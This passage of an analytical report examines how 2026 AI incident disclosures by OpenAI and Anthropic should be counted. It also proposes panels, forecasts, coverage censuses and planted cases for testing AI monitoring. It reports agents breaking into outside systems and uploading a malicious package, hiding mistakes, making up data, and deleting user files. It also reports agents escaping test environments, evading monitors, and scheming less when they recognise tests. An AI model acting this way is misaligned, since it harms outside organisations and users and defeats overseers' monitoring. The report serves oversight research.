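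The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach at first had not noticed anything. Without the search, the incidents might never have been discovered. One attack partly failed because a public software repository automatically removed a malicious package that Claude had uploaded. By then, the package had been online for about an hour and had run on 15 real systems, and apparently nobody traced it to Anthropic.

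In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. Its earlier search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review more closely. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that these records do not contain many more such incidents, although Claude could not find any that the initial scan had filtered out.

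The incident rate depends heavily on which records are counted as opportunities for an incident. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven runs out of 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million. The first rate is more useful because it covers only cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have got online. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably came from work in which such an incident could not have happened. But even the smaller set may include many runs in which the internet connection was closed.

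Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, after a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. Any classification of the incidents by cause made in July would therefore have needed revision.

The company then tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three main incidents. New monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught them. But a monitor that reads the chain of thought afterwards missed the malicious package, because Claude's repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to classify the activity as causing no real harm.

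### What OpenAI disclosed in September

OpenAI did not voluntarily disclose everything it knew. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

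OpenAI had known about this incident for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the behaviour was similar to cases it had already shared. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them.

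On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour and a procedure for publishing more. In some cases, models hid mistakes, made up data, or uploaded files to public websites without asking. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can now flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if the case is ready to disclose, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving other organisations can take longer.

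The new procedure will probably increase the number of reports even if the models behave as before. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI admitting that it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report. OpenAI also warned that the six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

On 25 September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations whose websites or services its agents had affected during training and testing, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) gives a total of more than 100 by 26 September. Any growth in that total reflects OpenAI's progress through its old records and doesn't show whether agents were misbehaving more that week.

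The number of organisations affected can also differ from the number of incidents. One agent may affect ten websites, and posts by thousands of agents may affect only one, as on the German wiki. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had got around monitors or other safeguards, most with no known tangible harm. A journalist writing in early October could therefore have put the number at six, more than 100 or tens of thousands, depending on what they counted.

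### How long detection took

Detection delay is the time from the start of an incident until the developer recognises it. The table gives approximate delays for four cases. The dates for the uploaded file come from The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

| Case | Where it arose | Began | Developer recognised it | Delay |
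|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uploads a file so that it can cite it | OpenAI's testing | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 7 months |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Anthropic's testing | January 2026 | August 2026 | 7 months |
| Earliest of the three incidents Anthropic reported in July | Anthropic's testing | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 3 months |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI's testing | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days |

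The shorter delays further down the table do not show that detection is getting faster. An incident from July that came to light by September cannot have a delay of seven months. Other July incidents may still be undiscovered, and any found later will have longer delays. A fair comparison would follow each month's incidents for the same length of time.

In all four cases, the developer had records that could have revealed the problem earlier. Storing them was still useful. Without them, Anthropic could not have found a January incident in August, though by then it was too late to prevent any harm.

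The agents in all four cases were taking tests instead of doing real work, so none of the cases strictly comes from deployment. In the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the companies had also switched off safeguards that their customers' versions have. A business that uses Claude to sort invoices therefore cannot estimate its own risk from these incidents.

The tests still harmed outsiders. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm, because a capable misaligned model will cause harm before then, during training or internal testing. The 2026 cases support this for harm to computer systems.

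Public use produced different kinds of incidents. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) collects news reports from July that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted people's files and whole databases without permission. OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand, so this type of failure was not a complete surprise. Reports of incidents from public use probably overrepresent visible damage, because customers tend to notice missing files quickly but may never notice that an agent has put a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

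### How an event enters a database

The best-known public collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit published reports of harm involving AI, and editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event. Stanford University's AI Index takes its yearly count from this database, so the two are not independent evidence. The 2026 edition of the Index counted 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

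Recorded incidents rose by 55%. If AI use doubled over the same period and nothing else changed, incidents per use fell by about 22% (1.55/2 = 0.78). But the database covers everything from driverless cars to fraud with faked videos. A rise in such fraud shows that more criminals are using AI, which has little to do with whether an agent does what its user expects.

The count also misses incidents that become public after it is published. OpenAI's model uploaded its file in October 2025, but the public did not learn of it until September 2026, months after Stanford had published its figure for 2025. A yearly count should therefore rise for some time after the year ends, so the most recent year will look better than it was.

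The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI and uses AI to label them. An event that no newspaper covers is unlikely to appear. News coverage can also lead to a page when there was no incident. OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), for example, exists because newspapers covered a piece of research. The monitor classed at least one of the articles as "Complementary Information" rather than as an incident or a hazard. Somebody counting incidents would therefore leave this page out, even though it appears on the monitor.

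METR keeps a narrower list that covers only AI agents. For METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an AI agent searched public documents for cases reported in enough detail to use. Of the cases it found, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its recent models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had published more individual cases in a form METR could use, so these counts don't mean that its agents misbehaved seven times as often as OpenAI's.

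METR's list had grown to 44 incidents by late August, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR warns that it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

Incident counts can rise even if AI systems behave exactly as before. After the Hugging Face break-in, reporters had a reason to cover events they would previously have ignored. Laws such as California's now require developers to report some serious incidents. Better monitoring also reveals more incidents.

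Incident totals also depend on what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that took part. Anthropic counted four runs that attacked the same organisation as a single incident. Either method is reasonable, but a trend that mixes the two can't show whether incidents are becoming more common.

### Adjusting for use and detection

A simple equation separates the causes of a rising count:

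reports = exposure × true rate × chance of detection

Here the chance of detection is the chance that an incident is both noticed and reported. Suppose agents do 100 million tasks in one year and 400 million the next, while incident reports rise from 20 to 80.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 million | 400 million |
| Reports | 20 | 80 |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 40% |
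| True number of incidents | 100 | 200 |
| True rate per million tasks | 1 | 0.5 |

Reports have quadrupled and the true number of incidents has doubled, but the true rate has halved. A customer deciding whether to give an agent one more task cares most about the rate, while a government worried about total harm should care more about the number of incidents.

Dividing the reports by the number of tasks gives 0.2 reports per million tasks in both years. The improvement does not show up in this figure because better detection exactly offsets the lower incident rate.

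The result depends on the figures for detection. If the chance of detection had stayed at 20%, the true rate would still be 1 per million, and if it had fallen to 10%, the true rate would have doubled to 2 per million.

An incident goes through several steps before the public hears about it. Suppose a monitor flags half of all incidents, staff recognise half of the flagged cases as serious, and the company publishes half of those. The public then hears about one incident in eight. If the company starts to publish every case that its staff recognise as serious, the number of reports doubles without any change in the models or the monitors. OpenAI's new procedure mainly affects publication. Its trouble before the Hugging Face break-in was mostly with recognition, since tools and staff had detected the agents' activity but staff had not recognised how serious it was.

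The chance of detection also varies by type of incident. Somebody will probably notice if an agent shuts down a large company's website, so counts of such events should be fairly complete. But these events are rare, so chance has a large effect on the counts. If one happens in a year, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from one in 40 years to more than five a year (the 95% range for a count of one). The Hugging Face break-in shows that such an event can happen, but cannot by itself show that they are becoming more common.

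### Two readings of the 2026 disclosures

The year's disclosures can be read as showing that AI systems are becoming less predictable, and some of the best evidence for this comes from the developers. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that models' abilities had grown faster than the company expected, though Chen also blamed weak internal controls. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

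OpenAI's review of old training records also found an increase in misbehaviour that is hard to attribute to better detection. The company used its latest monitors to examine a training run that contributed to the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Elaborate forms of cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common as the run went on. The same monitors examined the early and late parts of the run, so the increase was probably real, but the finding concerns only one unreleased model, which the company has since withdrawn.

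Some of the Hugging Face incident was predictable in hindsight. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before July. OpenAI found that these 198 tasks, 22% of the test, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A forecaster who knew these tasks were unsolved could have guessed which agents would look for a way to cheat, since models often do so when they are stuck. It would have been much harder to guess that hundreds of agents would work together to break into another company.

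Developers and outsiders may instead be finding more of what was already happening. The timing supports this. Anthropic began looking because of OpenAI's announcement and found its first three incidents within two days. Financial Express lists at least two of OpenAI's six cases as discovered on 25 May, including the one from the previous October. A review of old records would explain this better than a sudden outbreak of misbehaviour.

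Many security experts also told Axios that basic precautions could have prevented a lot of these incidents. On that view, the companies' security was lax, and the models' behaviour was less remarkable than it looked. This is partly fair, especially for Anthropic's incidents, which needed an open internet connection. But a weaker model would have done little with that connection, so the precautions a company needs depend on what its models can do.

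The worst cases can also stay hidden despite better detection. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* discusses OpenAI models that escaped their restricted test environments largely to announce that they had finished their work. Mowshowitz points out that people would not hear about models that escaped for other reasons without announcing it. The known cases may therefore be less serious than the unknown ones.

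The evidence about newer models is mixed. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the latest of its three models had stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. But when the company reran that model from different points in the transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. Anthropic also found that the kind of biased reasoning behind the incidents had generally declined across its released models, except in Claude Mythos 5. A newer model could misbehave less often than its predecessors and still do more damage when it does.

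Increased searching explains much of why so many cases became public between July and September, but not why agents broke into Hugging Face or why OpenAI did not expect it. The best way to tell whether incidents became more common or were just found more often is to search old and new records with the same method. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts comes closest to this. The earliest serious incident it found was from January 2026, although the company had been running cybersecurity tests since February 2025. If the scan covered the 2025 tests as thoroughly as the later ones, either the models had become more capable of such attacks or the faulty connection was new.

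## How the claim could be tested properly

Much of the evidence so far comes from one-off studies or from companies measuring their own products. A better test would repeat the same measurements for several years and specify in advance which results would refute the claim. Four measurements would cover most of the claim.

| Measurement | Who could run it | Result that would count against the claim |
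|---|---|---|
| A partly secret panel of tasks, rerun on every release | A government institute such as AISI, or a university group | Newer models are no more consistent than their higher accuracy would explain, and give no better warning of failure |
| Forecasts of misbehaviour rates, registered before release | Developers and outside forecasters, with an independent scorer | The best forecasts get no closer to the actual rates from one release to the next |
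| A census of coverage | Developers, checked by an auditor, and statistics agencies for other companies | The monitored share of all use stays level or falls |
| Harmless planted cases | Outsiders working inside the developer | Monitors catch a smaller share as the agents improve |

Falling recall would not refute the bare statement that monitoring is becoming wider, but it would remove much of the reason to welcome it.

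### A panel that developers cannot study

Suppose the panel has 400 tasks from customer service, coding and office work, and each model tries every task ten times. Half the tasks are public so other researchers can check the grading, and the rest are secret so developers can't train on them. If a new model does much better than its predecessor on the public half but not on the secret half, it has probably been trained on the public tasks.

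Testers who send a secret task to a company's model also reveal it to the company. They would need a contract that stops the company from keeping their prompts, and should still replace some of the secret tasks every year. They should run the old and new models in the same week with the same software, so companies would have to keep retired models available to them. Rerunning the tasks every month on a model whose name hasn't changed would measure how much its behavior drifts.

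A panel of this size could detect changes that the 26 airline tasks could not. If the share of tasks with mixed results fell from 20% to 12%, the number of such tasks would fall by 32 on a 400-task panel, far more than chance would explain, but by only about two on the airline benchmark.

Even a large panel may be a poor guide to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to generalize from test results to other settings. One reason is that models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and testers with enough access can measure this effect. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant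 information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The panel's testers could repeat this experiment on each new model, but only if the developer let them edit its reasoning, which ordinary customers can't do.

The panel should also include models that only the developer's staff use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that pre-release tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

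### Forecasts that nobody can replace

Before each release, the developer would give an outside body a forecast for every kind of misbehaviour on a fixed list. Each forecast would state a rate and a range that should contain the actual rate nine times out of ten. It would also name the grader, the customers and the weeks it covers. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5.4, but it chose the list, scored itself and replaced its forecasts after the release. If the outside body kept the dated originals, a developer could still submit improved forecasts later, but everyone would see which came first.

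Outsiders could enter rival forecasts based on public conversation datasets such as WildChat, or on the previous model's rates. After eight weeks, the scorer would run the grader on a random sample of real conversations and check some of the results by hand. The grader would run inside the company's systems to protect privacy.

Twenty kinds of misbehaviour and five releases would give 100 forecasts. If the 90% ranges are well calibrated, about 90 should contain the actual rate, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. A score of 84 or lower would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This calculation treats the forecasts as independent, but they are not quite independent, because one fault in a simulation can make many forecasts for the same release too low. Mediocre scores on all five releases would therefore be stronger evidence of poor forecasting than a terrible score on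 one.

A forecaster can capture almost any answer by giving a wide enough range, so the scorer should also publish the multiplicative errors. If deployed AI is becoming more predictable in this sense, the median error for common misbehaviour should fall over the years, say from 1.5 to 1.2. If it were still 1.5 after three years, this part of the claim would have failed, even if misbehaviour had become much rarer.

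### Counting what goes unmonitored

A coverage percentage means little unless the company says what it is a percentage of. Suppose a company monitors 90 agent runs of ten actions each, but not another ten runs of 1,000 actions each. It has monitored 90% of its runs but only about 8% of its agents' actions (900/10,900). A census should give both figures and break them down by what the agents had permission to do.

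The total should come from billing or computing records instead of the monitor's log. A run that bypasses the monitor may not appear in that log, but it still uses chips that somebody pays for.

OpenAI's experience shows why outsiders should check the count. In March 2026, the company said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic went unmonitored. METR and Redwood Research later found that about 10% of the coding traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). Either the March figure was too low or coverage got worse within months.

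Anthropic says that most of its high-risk internal use happens where it has monitors, but it gives no percentages. Diario TI reports that the company reviews some traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, and that the incidents in its cybersecurity tests were in that traffic. If the sampling was random, the chance that it included any of the six runs Anthropic disclosed in July was about 1.2% (1 − 0.998⁶). Counting such traffic as "monitored" would be misleading, so the census should list it separately.

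A statistics agency could use its business surveys to ask companies that only use AI what share of their agents' actions a monitor examined last month. Many companies probably couldn't answer, which would itself be worth knowing. The census should list private use of open-weight models as unknown instead of leaving it out of the total.

### Planted cases and recall

Calculating a monitor's recall requires knowing how many problems there were, which nobody knows in real use. Testers can instead plant problems they know about. They have an agent do something forbidden but harmless, such as copying a fake password from a dummy file, then mix the record into ordinary traffic and see whether the monitor flags it.

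The test should also cover the human reviewers, who are the next stage after the monitor in GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. They shouldn't know which cases are planted, and the whole system's recall should be the share of planted cases that they recognise as serious.

Suppose a monitor catches 45 of 50 planted cases. Its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% range of roughly 79% to 96%. The range comes from a formula called the Wilson interval, which works better than a simple plus-or-minus margin when a rate is close to 100%:

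range = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.9, n is 50 and z is 1.96. If the same monitor flagged 40 real incidents that quarter, the true total would be about 42 to 51, provided it catches real incidents as often as planted ones. Fifty cases are also too few to show whether recall is changing. Testers would need about 200 cases in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%.

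Real incidents may well be harder to catch than planted ones. Testers can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of, and the monitor's designers tend to have thought of the same kinds. An agent told to misbehave may also do it clumsily, while one that misbehaves in pursuit of its task may have a plausible reason for every step. Some failures, such as Astra's poor work on safety research, have no single forbidden act for a tester to imitate.

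METR's early monitorability evaluations had some of these problems. METR gave agents an ordinary task and a secret second one, such as copying a phrase into a particular file. A monitor that was told only about the ordinary task then read the record, with its threshold set to flag 5% of innocent runs. When GPT-5 completed the secret task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average without seeing its reasoning and 80% of the time with it. But few agents seriously tried to hide what they were doing, and some older ones announced the secret task in their output.

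But some of METR's cases were unusually hard. An agent could solve a short puzzle in its reasoning and leave only a number in a file, which even a careful human reader might miss. Planted cases can also make a monitor look worse than it is. Testers can check by comparing its results on planted cases with its results on real incidents that were discovered in other ways, such as through customers' complaints. If a monitor catches 90% of planted cases but flagged only 60% of those incidents, the planted cases are probably too easy.

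METR also found that monitors caught more when they were more capable, and that more capable agents escaped detection more often. Recall measured against last year's agents may therefore be out of date. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* recommends testing on cases where testers can know for certain whether the problem is present, ideally from a source they can easily refresh as agents change.

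### The limits of testing

Safety engineers have long known that testing can't establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs that control systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. The strictest requirement they discuss is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that met this requirement would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

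Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Optimists can therefore cite repaired faults as evidence that common failures can quickly become rare, but not that the remaining failures are rare enough for the most dangerous work.

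Two monitors that each miss 10% of problems will together miss 1% only if their misses are independent. Butler and Finelli warn against assuming independence, citing an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Two monitors built from similar language models could easily miss the same problems too, so testers should test both together on planted cases.

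Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The number of miles without a death that would show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars were at least as safe is:

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

This is the rule of three applied to miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far, assuming nobody died. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer. The injury rate is easier to test because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. The same fleet could drive that in two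 months.

Evidence about AI agents can build up faster than evidence about driverless cars, because a popular agent may do millions of jobs within weeks. But most of those jobs come after release, too late to affect the decision to release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) makes the same point about cars, whose safety may be impossible to gauge accurately until very many are on the roads. Releasing an agent to a few customers first would reduce the problem but not remove it.

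Replacing models every few months makes the evidence weaker still. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Derek M. Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that the calculation for cars assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Suppose five models in a row each do ten million jobs without a disaster. Because they are different systems, the 95% upper limit on the disaster rate is 3 in 10 million jobs for each model, rather than the 3 in 50 million it would be if they were all the same system. The sixth model starts with no record, and its users will probably give it harder jobs.

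Registered forecasts could recover some of the lost evidence. If forecasts based on each model's record had repeatedly come close to its successor's actual rates, people would have a reason to give the current model's record some weight when judging the next one. That reason would be much weaker for disasters, since there would have been none to forecast.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Several of these measurements require outsiders to have access to a developer's internal systems, which is known as embedded evaluation. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes that developers make specific claims for evaluators to check. A developer should be able to say that training did not reward the model for subverting the developer's controls, that strong tests did not bring out such behaviour, that the model never attempted it during internal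 use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) extended this to monitoring a developer's own agents. Three of its six proposed claims are that monitors operate wherever the developer uses AI internally, that they would detect a rogue deployment (roughly, a model running outside its developer's control), and that the monitors can be trusted. A census could test whether monitors cover all internal use, and planted cases could test whether they detect rogue deployments. Testing whether the monitors can be trusted needs separate work, because developers often build them from their own internal models.

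Apollo's pilot with OpenAI, announced on 16 November, places six Apollo staff inside OpenAI for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms. Apollo will publish two reports, one of which covers internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

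Critics say this is much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four participating organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

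The lack of staff messages is a weakness. Planted cases can show that staff fail to act on a warning, as happened before the Hugging Face break-in, but an evaluator would need to read those messages to find out why. Apollo can still learn a good deal from training data, monitoring records and the models themselves.

A single four-month pilot can't show a trend either. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments of internal monitoring, security controls and model alignment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Those reports would be frequent enough to show whether coverage and recall were rising.

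### Cost, secrecy and training to the test

Testing agents is already expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluating several agents on one cybersecurity benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in usage fees, before counting the engineers' time. Planted cases also take reviewers' time. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or about 600 a quarter. Planting 200 cases a quarter would add 180 alerts if the monitor caught 90% of them. That is a lot for a small team, but a company that spends billions on computing could hire more reviewers.

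Who should pay the evaluators is harder to settle. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The auditors that the White House Accord requires could face the same conflict of interest. If developers paid into a common fund that chose the evaluators, an evaluator would be less likely to lose its next contract over an unwelcome finding.

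Developers also have legitimate secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares inspecting AI with arms control. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, partly because each visit that reassured one side was also a chance to spy on the other. The comparison is imperfect because governments can compel AI companies to accept inspectors, but evaluators face a similar trade-off between verification and secrecy.

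METR and Redwood Research accepted strict terms for their pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's devices. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups found several weaknesses, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

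A developer has good reason to withhold details of an unfixed weakness, since an attacker or an agent could use them. But without revealing how its monitors work, it could publish its monitoring coverage, the number of planted cases and the number caught. If it published these figures every quarter and an outsider checked them, they would be enough to test much of the claim about monitoring.

The most serious difficulty is that a measure can lose its meaning once developers train models to do well on it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that special training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that the trained models might also have become better at recognising tests. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred only under test conditions.

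A measure can mislead even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, all of which misbehave in 10% of runs, tests each version 500 times and releases the one with the best score. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.1 × 0.9/500), or 1.3 percentage points, and the best of 20 scores will be about 7.5% on average. The released model would appear to misbehave a quarter less often than it does. A fresh set of tasks would give a rate of about 10%, so the scorer should keep some tasks that the developer has never used to choose between versions.

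Testers can also check that their tests still work. Guan and colleagues showed that their monitorability tests could detect simple models trained to obscure their reasoning. Each year, the people who run the panel could ask a developer for a model trained to behave well only when it recognises a test. If that model passed, a good score from an ordinary model would be little reassurance.
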